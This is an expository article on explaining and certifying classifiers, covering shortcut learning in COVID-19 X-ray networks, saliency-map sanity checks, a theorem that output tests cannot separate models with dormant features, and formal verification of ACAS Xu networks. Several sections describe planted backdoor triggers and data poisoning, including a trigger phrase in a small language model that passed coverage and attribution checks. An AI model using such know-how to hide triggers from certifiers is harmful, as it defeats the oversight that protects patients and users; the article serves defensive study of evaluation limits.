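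Early in the pandemic, many teams published classifiers that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt networks of this kind and tested them at new hospitals. They made hundreds of variants because the original teams had published instructions for building their models but not the trained models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

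The first dataset replicated what those teams had used. Its 408 COVID-19 images came from a public collection assembled from journal figures and websites, and its negative images came from NIH. A classifier could therefore use any difference between the two sources, such as an arrow that a journal author had drawn, to tell positive images from negative ones. The second dataset looked safer because its 1,596 positive images and 96,270 negative ones came from the same region of Spain, although from different sets of hospitals and different years.

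Networks trained on the first dataset did well on held-out images from it but lost half their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out images from their own dataset and badly on the other, which surprised the researchers. To test other explanations, they tried simpler networks, and then counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. The second check mattered because some infected patients have normal X-rays. The gap remained in both cases.

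DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. Half of it had disappeared at the new hospitals, and they argued that part of the rest could also come from shortcuts. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray, even at a new hospital. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both datasets, a classifier could use sex to improve its predictions in both. The researchers measured the drop in performance, but for the rest they showed only that such a shortcut was available, not how much the classifiers used it.

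### How software computes a heat map

The simplest heat map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Let S(I) be the score that the network gives to "pneumonia" for an image I. The function S is very complicated, but close to one particular image I₀ a straight-line approximation will do:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Each entry of w measures how much the score changes when one pixel gets slightly brighter. The software computes all the entries in a single backward pass through the network, then colours each pixel by the absolute value of its entry.

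However, a slope can mislead. Once a network has recognised a metal token, making the token slightly brighter may hardly change the score, so the map will leave the token dark even though it determined the diagnosis. Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the slopes along a path from a blank image, where the token is absent, to the actual X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues used a later variant, expected gradients, which starts from many real images without COVID-19 and averages the results, so the map doesn't depend on the choice of a single starting image.

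Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took a different route. An image network has layers that scan for patterns, and the last of these produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid records where in the image one pattern occurs. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map Aₖ a weight, which is the average effect of its cells on the score y:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

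Here Z is the number of cells in the grid. It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces any negative total with zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose there are two feature maps, one for cloudy tissue with a weight of 0.5 and one for ribs with a weight of −0.2. In a cell where the maps have values of 4 and 1, the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and the cell lights up. Where the values are 0 and 3, the total is −0.6, and the cell stays dark. Grad-CAM therefore shows evidence for a diagnosis but not evidence against it. It is also coarse, often using a grid of 14 by 14 cells. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell then covers about 143 by 143 pixels, which can be larger than the abnormality.

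In the COVID-19 study, some maps highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. Many also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, image corners or the diaphragm. For one image of a patient with COVID-19, the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

A heat map shows where a network is responding but not why. A bright shoulder could mean that the network is responding to bone, the patient's posture or how someone cropped the picture. So the team also trained two image generators. One altered X-rays without COVID-19 until another network could no longer tell them from X-rays with it, and the second did the reverse. Training also required that converting an image there and back return roughly the original, which discouraged needless changes.

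The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as real disease would, but they also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers usually reversed their answers when given the altered images. At least some of the changes must therefore have affected the answers, but the result does not show which, because the generators made them all at once.

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

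In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to test the maps themselves without an expert. The tester computes a map for an image, replaces the network's weights with random numbers and computes the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if the map stays much the same, the original map did not show what the network had learned.

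They randomised the layers one after another, starting at the output, and compared the maps at each stage. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each step backwards, gave nearly the same map however many layers they had randomised. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation to get a sharper picture.

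When the team applied integrated gradients to a photograph of a bird, people could still make out the bird in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomised. But the signs of the pixel scores lost almost all relation to the original signs as soon as the top layers were randomised. Anyone looking at a map that shows only the size of each score would have missed this change.

In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in an image of a handwritten zero. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, simple software that traces outlines without access to the network or the labels. On a chest X-ray, such a map would trace the ribs and the heart, and a doctor might well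 find it convincing.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the verdict on guided backpropagation, having found that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images. In a photograph of a single object, nearly any method highlights that object, whether or not the network has learned anything. The researchers built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed, as did the plain gradient.

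Researchers still use the weight-randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran it on a new kind of image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and concluded that the maps show what the model sees. The test doesn't establish this, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight pixels that didn't decide the answer.

### Maps against radiologists

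Researchers can also check whether a heat map marks the disease. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on a set of test X-rays. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how well people agree. The researchers compared seven heat-map methods with the first pair's outlines. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* dates the journal version to October 2022. The figures here are from the July 2022 preprint.

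They used two scores. The first, intersection over union, divides the area that two outlines share by the total area they cover. Two outlines of 100 squares each that share 50 squares score 50/150, or 0.33. The second, the hit rate, is how often the hottest pixel of the map lies inside the radiologists' outline.

Grad-CAM did best of the seven, but on average it was 26.6% worse than the second group of radiologists on overlap and 29.4% worse on hits. It did worst on lung lesions, which are often small, with an overlap 76.2% below theirs. On consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap was 56.1% higher than theirs, perhaps partly because radiologists disagree about the edges of cloudy areas.

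A high diagnostic score did not guarantee a good heat map. The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969. Yet even among the images it classified correctly, the hottest pixel lay on the device in only 36%.

Saporta and colleagues explain why comparing the maps with radiologists' outlines cannot show whether the maps are bad. A map may miss the device because the method is poor, or because the method is good and the network relied on another part of the image, which an inspector would want to know. The comparison measures whether a map is plausible, but measuring whether it is faithful would require knowing what the network used.

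The same problem affects comparisons with radiologists' eye movements. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) reported a similarity of 0.63 between one radiologist's gaze and the others', against 0.44 for the best version of Grad-CAM. But everyone tends to look at the middle of an X-ray. On a measure that allowed for this, the similarity between radiologists was only 0.03, so their gaze is a weak standard for judging a map.

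### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Researchers can plant a shortcut themselves to know what a network uses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, which the network used to estimate bone age, they added the hospital tag "MGH" to every training image of a child before puberty. In other versions, the cue was stripes or a blurred background.

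They then confirmed that each flawed network relied on its cue by adding the cue to images the network had put in another class and counting how many moved to the planted class. They considered a network flawed if more than 85% moved and sound if fewer than 10% did.

The researchers tested four heat-map methods with three comparisons, each using a similarity score. By their rule of thumb, a score of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and one above 0.75 is high. The ranges below are for the hand X-rays with the tag.

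- **The tester knows about the tag.** The team showed the flawed network images with the tag and compared its maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The scores were 0.65 to 0.81, so the maps did find it.
- **The tester does not know.** The images had no tag, and the team compared the flawed network's maps with a sound network's. Three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39 and guided backpropagation scored 0.75.
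- **False alarms.** The team showed tagged images to the sound network, which ignores the tag. Its maps still matched the ideal map for the flawed network at 0.46 to 0.61.

The false alarms are perhaps the most awkward result for an inspector, because a bright tag on a map does not prove that the network uses the tag. The result for the unknown tag is harder to interpret. The two networks' maps did differ, since a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 is weak by Adebayo and colleagues' own rule of thumb, but they take the result to mean that the maps give no warning. In practice the difference would be little help, because an inspector has no sound network to compare with the one under test, and nothing in the maps of untagged hands would suggest a tag. With the blurred background, every method performed poorly even when the tester knew what to look for.

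The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some were warned that there might be a shortcut. Without explanations, both groups gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 4. With explanations, the median among those who had no warning fell only to 3. Among those who had been warned, only one method, TCAV, brought the median down to 2. TCAV measures how strongly a network responds to a concept that the user names and illustrates with examples, so it can find a tag only if someone thinks to ask about tags.

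*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanation methods may detect shortcuts that the user does not know about. The disagreement is partly about the measure, because a statistical test can detect a difference between two sets of maps even when a person looking at them cannot tell what is wrong.

### From suspicious map to changed score

Defenders of explanations can accept most of this, because they need a heat map only to suggest where to look. A separate experiment can then test any suspicion it raises. DeGrave and colleagues, who call explainable AI "a prerequisite to clinical deployment", carried out both steps on their COVID-19 networks.

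The maps had highlighted the left-right markers, whose style differed between the positive and negative sources. If the networks were using that style as a cue, moving a marker from a positive image to a negative one should raise the predicted odds of COVID-19. The researchers swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image. As a control, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, because pasting anything into an X-ray might change a network's prediction.

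The score they recorded was the log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of disease. For the negative image, it rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds of COVID-19 by about a million, enough to turn one-in-a-million odds into about even odds. For the positive image, it fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. Going by the study's p-values, none of the 1,000 random swaps had a larger effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one.

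They did the same with the shoulders, which tended to be at the top edge of the positive images. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners raised the log odds by 6.57, which multiplies the odds by about 700. These figures come from individual images, so they measure how much a marker or a posture can change the score, but not how many diagnoses depend on such features.

The altered image is much better evidence than the map, because it tests the network's behaviour directly and would have exposed a false alarm. It also needs no access to the weights. Its weakness is that someone has to suspect the marker first. A map can help people notice a visible object in a corner, but it is unlikely to help with a slight blur or a scanner's characteristic grey tones, which are spread over the whole image. Zech's team found that most regions of an X-ray carry traces of the hospital.

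One way to avoid this is to look for shortcuts in the data before training a classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detective" networks, each designed to detect one cue. If a detective can tell the COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. This method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three was the Spanish collection that supplied DeGrave's second set of positive images. That collection could still contain other shortcuts, and DeGrave's team had paired it with negative images from a different collection.

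Zech's team found the inverted colours by reviewing X-rays by hand. More recently, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes software that automates some of this work by checking large collections of X-rays and picking out a subset for people to review. The paper names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically usable COVID-19 models.

Better data collection would remove some shortcuts. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative images, so that a model cannot get the answer just by recognising the hospital. They also want clinicians to help list the likely confounders in advance. A radiographer, for example, would already know about the metal tokens.

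## A theorem on what output tests cannot show

The X-ray classifiers did well in tests and badly at new hospitals because the test images contained the same shortcuts as the training images. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove a general version of this problem, that two models can give identical results on every case in a test set, however large, and still behave very differently on other data. They conclude that a certifier must examine how a model decides as well as what it outputs. The theorem is correct, but it covers fewer kinds of output test than they claim.

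### Two certificates and a proof

Shakhovska and colleagues define a prediction-side certificate as anything that a tester can calculate from the inputs in the certification data, the right answers and the model's outputs. Examples include accuracy and calibration, which compares the model's confidence with how often it is right. Their experiments mostly use conformal coverage. The model gives a set of possible labels instead of one, and the tester sets the cut-off for including a label so that the set should contain the right answer 90% of the time. Coverage is how often the set does contain the right answer. A less confident model can still have high coverage if it gives larger sets.

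The explanation certificate uses the model's gradients, as the simplest heat maps do. Averaging their size over some reference inputs gives a profile φ, with one number per feature. The certifier then compares φ with a trusted profile φ₀:

F = 1 − D(φ, φ₀)

D is the cosine distance, which is 0 when the two profiles have the same proportions and 1 when they have no features in common. A fidelity F of 1 therefore means the model gives the features the same relative weights as the trusted profile does.

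The proof needs only one feature, v, that is always zero in the certification data. Suppose two models each answer yes if their score is above zero. Model A's score is 2x − 1, where x lies between 0 and 1, and model B's is 2x − 1 + 5v. On a certification case with x = 0.3, both models score −0.4 and answer no. Their scores match on every case with v = 0, so their accuracy, calibration, coverage and any other measure calculated from the certification outputs are identical, however many such cases are added.

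The gradients do differ. A's profile is 2 for x and 0 for v, and B's is 2 and 5. If A is the trusted model, B's fidelity is the cosine of the angle between the two profiles:

F = (2 × 2 + 0 × 5) / (2 × √29) ≈ 0.37

Now suppose that after release v equals 1 in 20% of cases. In those cases, B's score is 2x + 4, which is never below 4, so B always answers yes. If the correct answer is no in half of those cases and A is always correct, B is 10 percentage points less accurate than A, although no certification result distinguished the two.

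Shakhovska and colleagues prove that such a pair exists for any fidelity gap below 1 and any loss of accuracy below 50 points. A test that uses only the certification data and the models' outputs is therefore no more likely to flag B than to flag A by mistake. They also built a pair on simulated data by adding a column of zeros and giving it a weight of 8 in one model. Both models had an accuracy of 0.824 and a coverage of 0.882. Once the column became active, the accuracy of the model with that weight fell to 0.409.

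In practice, v could be a backdoor trigger, a sensor that gives no signal in normal conditions, or a marker that only one hospital places on its X-rays.

### Features that are almost always zero

Few real features stay at exactly zero, so Shakhovska and colleagues also prove an approximate version. Suppose v typically differs from zero by 0.01. B's score then moves by about 0.05, which changes the answer only if x is within 0.025 of 0.5. If x is spread evenly, the answer changes in about 2.5% of cases, and in fewer as v varies less. In a simulation where the standard deviation of v rose from 0 to 0.1, the two models' coverage differed by less than 0.005, while their fidelity differed by about 0.4 throughout.

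Alternatively, v could be 0 in nearly all cases and 1 in a few. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that if a trigger occurs in 0.1% of test cases, a tester needs 2,996 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Setting 3/n to 0.1% and solving for n gives nearly the same number, 3,000.

Srivastava also works out how wrong an estimate of the failure rate can be. Let ε be the share of test cases with the trigger, δ its share after release, L the extra loss it causes (on a scale from 0 to 1) and m the number of test cases. Then for either the safe or the unsafe model, the average error is at least

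(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on data with little snow and sold to someone who drives only in snow. Suppose the unsafe car always fails in snow and never otherwise, so that δ and L are both 1, and snow makes up 0.1% of the test data. After 100 test drives, the bound is 0.25 × 0.999^100, or about 0.23. No analysis of those drives can guarantee an average error below about 23 percentage points.

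### The competence envelope

Shakhovska and colleagues call the range of conditions in which a model passes both certificates its competence envelope. To pass, a model needs coverage of at least 0.88, slightly below the 0.90 target, and an explanation drift S of at most 0.20, where S = 1 − F. They test models under four kinds of stress: data that change over time, scarce training data, contaminated data and limited computing resources. If both certificates get steadily worse as the stress increases, the envelope ends where either one first fails. They prove that the envelope is never empty, which follows almost directly from the definitions because the reference profile comes from normal conditions, so F is 1 there.

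The main experiment used 30,066 messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on war. A simple linear classifier, trained on messages from January 2026, predicted from the text whether a message was in the most-forwarded or least-forwarded third. It was tested on each month up to May.

| Training messages | Coverage, January | Coverage, May | Accuracy, January | Explanation drift S, every month |
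|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.906 | 0.843 | 0.724 | 0.330 |
| 1,200 | 0.926 | 0.840 | 0.791 | 0.238 |
| 2,400 | 0.933 | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.180 |
| 4,000 | 0.953 | 0.810 | 0.867 | 0.128 |

Only four of the 25 combinations of month and training size that the team tried passed both certificates: January and February with 2,400 or 4,000 messages. Coverage fell over the months, while S depended only on the amount of training data. They found the same pattern in 36,642 Reddit posts about the climate, and concluded that each certificate detects failures that the other does not.

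The experiment's design explains part of this pattern. S compares the classifier's weights with reference weights, and the team tested the same January classifier every month, so S could not change. With scarce data, coverage stayed above its limit, but accuracy in January dropped from 87% to 72%. Accuracy is also a prediction-side certificate, so an ordinary output test would have revealed the problem.

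The explanation side also added more information about the classifier's actual error on Reddit than on Telegram. It raised the share of the variation in error that the team could account for from 57% to 67% on Reddit, but only from 74.8% to 75.5% on Telegram.

In the first contamination experiments, flipping 30% of the labels raised the error of the classifier trained on 4,000 Telegram messages from 21% to 33%. The researchers had expected scarce data and wrong labels to worsen each other's effects, but the two effects were roughly additive.

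Next, they simulated an attacker who plants a rare cue in some of the much-forwarded training messages and later adds it to other messages. With the cue in 80% of the much-forwarded messages, the classifier wrongly predicted wide forwarding for 88% of the attacker's messages, up from 28% with no poisoning. Coverage stayed at 0.90. Accuracy on validation data rose from 73% to 89% because those data also contained the cue.

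S rose from 0.098 to 0.177 as the attack got stronger but stayed below the limit of 0.20, so every poisoned classifier would have passed the explanation certificate. The highest value was also about the same as the 0.180 of the unpoisoned classifier trained on 2,400 messages. Individual features were more informative than the overall figure, because half of the twenty features that had gained the most importance belonged to the cue.

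To imitate a model compressed for weak hardware, the researchers set the smallest 70% of the classifier's weights to zero. S rose to 0.26, above its limit, while coverage on the March messages was 0.88. Coverage failed only when they removed 85% or more of the weights. At 70% it passed narrowly, since its limit is 0.88 and the uncompressed classifier had scored 0.872 for the same month in the main experiment.

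They also planted a trigger phrase in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they had adapted to the Telegram task. When 20% of the training messages in one class contained the phrase, the attack worked 99% of the time, and coverage on clean data stayed between 0.88 and 0.90. They expected this result from the theorem, although they ran each level of poisoning only once. Their explanation check, which used integrated gradients, also missed the backdoor, because none of the reference texts contained the phrase.

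A small change to model B shows why. If we replace 5v with 10 × max(0, v − 0.5), the new term still adds 5 when v = 1, but near v = 0 it adds nothing and its gradient is zero. On clean cases, the model's gradients are then identical to A's. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so any input reveals its weight on v, but a neural network may show no sign of the trigger until an input comes close to it. The proof therefore assumes reference inputs that activate every feature, but a tester who has such inputs can also run the model on them and check the answers.

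### Inputs that the tester chooses

Shakhovska and colleagues list certified adversarial robustness, a guarantee that small changes to an input will not change the answer, among the methods that cannot detect their pair. They also argue that black-box access alone is not enough to certify a model against this kind of failure before release, and suggest giving auditors the weights through escrow or secure facilities.

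Neither claim follows from the proof, which covers only the models' outputs on the certification data. A robustness test changes the inputs, so it collects outputs for cases outside that data. If a tester takes the case with x = 0.3 and sets v to 1, A still gives −0.4 but B gives 4.6, so one query is enough to tell them apart.

The tester can also measure the gradient this way. Raising v from 0 to 0.01 raises B's score by 0.05, and dividing 0.05 by 0.01 gives the weight of 5. Anyone who can choose inputs and see scores could calculate the explanation certificate for models A and B without access to their weights.

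This objection does not refute the theorem, whose definition of a prediction-side certificate excludes tests on chosen inputs. But even if outputs on the certification data are not enough, it does not follow that the certifier needs the weights. A robustness certificate could still miss B, for example if it covered changes to x but not to v.

Choosing inputs also becomes much less effective when the trigger is a combination of features. In a second result, Srivastava considers triggers scattered among the possible inputs without any pattern. Each query has the same small chance ε of finding one, however the tester uses the earlier answers, so m queries have at most an mε chance of finding one. If a trigger requires one exact setting of 30 on-off features, it is one of about 1.07 billion combinations, and a million queries would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

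White-box access could let a tester estimate the risk where output tests cannot, provided the tester can recognise the trigger mechanism inside the network. Srivastava proves that a detector only somewhat better than chance is enough, given enough samples. But those samples must include inputs from actual use, which a tester may not have before release.

### How common such pairs are, and what to compare them with

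The proof shows that a pair like A and B exists, but Shakhovska and colleagues do not claim that such pairs are typical. The closest evidence on whether they are comes from retraining. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random numbers at the start of the final training stage. The classifiers performed alike on the standard test set, but their scores varied more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The new camera supplied 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007).

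*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) did this on a larger scale. Its main experiments used 1,000 medical image classifiers in groups of 50, and the classifiers within each group again differed only in their random start. All but two had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of the best in their group. Yet the share of images whose diagnosis depended on the choice of classifier ranged from 1.2% in one blood cell group to 50% in one breast ultrasound group.

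So equal accuracy often hides differences between models. But a tester who compared the classifiers' answers image by image could find the differences that Lockfisch and colleagues measured, whereas the theorem's two models agree on every image. Neither study measured how often a model has a flaw that never affects its answers on the test data.

The explanation certificate also needs a trusted profile. The value of 0.37 could be calculated only because model A was available for comparison. A tester who has only B sees a weight of 5 on v and must decide whether that is a fault. If v marks patients on a ventilator, a large weight may be correct.

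A classifier may have a good reason to use a feature that has no link to the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes how gradients, SHAP and many other methods give importance to variables that have no statistical association with the right answer. For example, an X-ray classifier might subtract the brightness of the background from the brightness of the lungs to correct for exposure. The background would then have a large weight even though it contains no information about the patient.

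Shakhovska and colleagues got their reference profile by training the same kind of classifier on plenty of clean data. A hospital buying a finished product usually can't do that. If the reference model had the same flaw as the product, F would be 1 and the product would pass.

Sound models may also differ from each other. In the study *Signal or noise?*, networks that classify heart recordings were retrained with different random seeds. All the networks performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The proof by Caraker and colleagues implies that some such disagreement is unavoidable. A strict limit on S would therefore reject some sound models, and the poisoning experiment suggests that a loose limit would accept compromised ones.

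### Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

Other theorems limit what the explanations themselves can show. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output for a set of baseline cases. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would have on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

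Suppose a loan model's only input is income. It gives 60 points to an applicant who earns $50,000 and 40 points at the baseline income of $20,000. Completeness requires income's score to be 20, the difference between the two outputs, whatever the model does between those incomes. In one model, the points might rise steadily from 40 to 60 and keep rising. In another, they might climb to 70 at $40,000, fall to 60 at $50,000 and keep falling. The explanation is the same for both models, although a pay rise would help the applicant under the first and hurt them under the second.

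Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is possible for any local behaviour and any attribution score, provided the class of models is moderately rich, as neural networks are. Suppose someone uses the score to decide whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Let sensitivity be the lowest chance, over all models in which it rises, that they correctly say so, and let specificity be the same for models in which it falls. The theorem states that

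specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all, which is what an inspector checking for a shortcut wants to know.

This is a worst case over all possible models, so a method could still do well on the models people actually train. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the change in output with the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, simpler methods such as the plain gradient were sometimes much better. On images, every method was close to guessing.

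*InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that these tests concern a whole neighbourhood of values, while a SHAP value describes a single point. It argues that one can easily answer the same questions with SHAP by using the full curve of each feature's effect, and that the method's real weakness is handling interactions between features. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but people do use single values to answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise this practice and cite a study of clinical trials which took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

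The theorem has exceptions. All the methods work for linear models, and the plain gradient is reliable for questions about a sufficiently small change. The second exception helps the explanation certificate of Shakhovska and colleagues, which uses gradients, but only near the inputs where those gradients are calculated. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves further impossibility results for gradients, many of which also apply to any explanation derived from them.

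Together, the two sets of theorems pose a problem for certifiers, because adding a standard explanation to an output test need not provide any independent evidence. For a linear model, the SHAP value of a feature is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. In the certification data, v is always zero, so its SHAP value in model B is 5 × (0 − 0) = 0. A certifier who ran both an accuracy test and a SHAP chart on those data would pass B on both, even though reading the weight directly would have exposed it.

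Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the question exactly and then running the model many times to answer it. Suppose a tester wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1% or more. If the output can never change faster than the input, each random query has at least a 40% chance of revealing such an effect. Five queries find it with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, with no false alarms. For ten features together, the tester needs about 20,000 queries to have more than a 90% chance of finding an effect. The number of queries also depends on how abruptly the output can change. If it can change 100 times as fast as the input, the tester needs about 575 queries for a 90% chance, even with a single feature.

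An explanation can still help a tester decide which features to try, as the heat maps did for the COVID-19 X-rays. If the network is small enough and the range of inputs is narrow enough, software can prove what the model does at every point in the range instead of testing only a sample.

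## An aircraft taxiing network: proofs of robustness and of explanations

A verifier is software that tries to prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in a given range. Someone first has to write the range and the requirement as formulas. The verifier then reads the network's weights and either proves the requirement holds, finds an input that breaks it, or runs out of time. Researchers have often used two experimental aircraft systems as test cases. ACAS Xu advises drones on how to avoid collisions, and TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image.

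### Collision advice from ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu's developers first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks that could replace the table and together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network contains 300 ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

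Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argue that this cannot rule out bad advice somewhere between the simulated points, because the inputs vary continuously. They built a verifier, also called Reluplex, and checked ten requirements, including these:

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
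| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (first of two versions) | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
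| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11.1 hours |

The refutation included an input for which the network's output differed from the original table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

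Another requirement was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. Of the 36 networks, 35 violated it, but the team decided this was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. So a refutation can also mean that someone wrote the wrong requirement. Likewise, a proof can show that a network meets a requirement that is itself wrong. These proofs also cover only single pieces of advice. The team left proving that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision for future work.

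### Interval bounds and branching

A network is locally robust at an input x if no input within a distance ε of x changes its output. Usually this means that every feature may move by up to ε at the same time. If the output is a number rather than a label, the requirement allows it to move by a small amount δ:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

Take a tiny network with two inputs, whose answer is the sign of

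y = relu(a + b) − relu(a − b)

At a = 1 and b = 0.5, y = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the answer is "positive". With ε = 0.2, a lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and b between 0.3 and 0.7. The sum a + b is then between 1.1 and 1.9, and the difference a − b is between 0.1 and 0.9. Therefore, y is at least 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 and at most 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8. These interval bounds prove that y stays positive.

The bounds are looser than necessary. The sum can be 1.1 only when a is low, and the difference can be 0.9 only when a is high, so the two can't happen together. Both ReLUs receive positive numbers throughout this range, so y = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, and the exact range of y is 0.6 to 1.4.

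With ε = 0.3, interval bounds put y between −0.2 and 2.1, which doesn't settle its sign. The difference a − b can now be negative, so the verifier branches on the second ReLU:

- If a − b is zero or more, y = 2b, which is at least 0.4.
- If a − b is negative, the second ReLU gives zero and y = a + b, which is at least 0.9.

Since y is positive in both branches, the verifier has proved robustness after all. With ε = 0.6, b can fall to −0.1. At a = 1, this gives y = 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, so the point a = 1, b = −0.1 is a counterexample.

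With 300 ReLUs there could be 2³⁰⁰ branches. Katz, Barrett and their team prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, bounds settle many of the ReLUs, and the team found that Reluplex often had to branch on only about 10% of the ReLUs.

Verification generally takes longer for a larger ε, because more ReLUs can switch. At one input to an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness for a distance of 0.01 and four hours for 0.1. At another input, it proved robustness for 0.025 but found a counterexample at 0.05, so a proof at one input is little evidence of robustness at another.

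A robustness proof also doesn't cover changes larger than ε. For example, the trigger v in the modified model B affects the score only when v is above 0.5, so a verifier that let v vary between 0 and 0.1 would prove the answer stable and miss the trigger.

### An explanation from the same calculation

In the small network with ε = 0.6, the sign of y can flip, and a verifier can also find which input matters. If b stays at 0.5 and a varies between 0.4 and 1.6, y is always between 0.9 and 1. If a stays at 1 and b varies, y can fall to −0.2. Fixing b guarantees a positive y, but fixing a does not, so {b} is a formal explanation of the answer "positive".

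*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) computes such explanations for images. It goes through the pixels one at a time, starting with those that seem to matter least. For each pixel, it uses a verifier to check whether the output can change when that pixel and all those already judged irrelevant vary by up to ε while the rest stay fixed. If the verifier proves that the output cannot change, VeriX marks the pixel as irrelevant. If the verifier finds a counterexample, VeriX adds the pixel to the explanation, and the counterexample shows how changing the pixel can alter the output.

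If every pixel is irrelevant, the network is locally robust at that image and the explanation is empty, so the same calculation tests robustness and produces the explanation. The verifier proves that the explanation is sufficient, whereas heat maps need a separate test of faithfulness. The explanation does not, however, describe the steps the network took to reach its answer.

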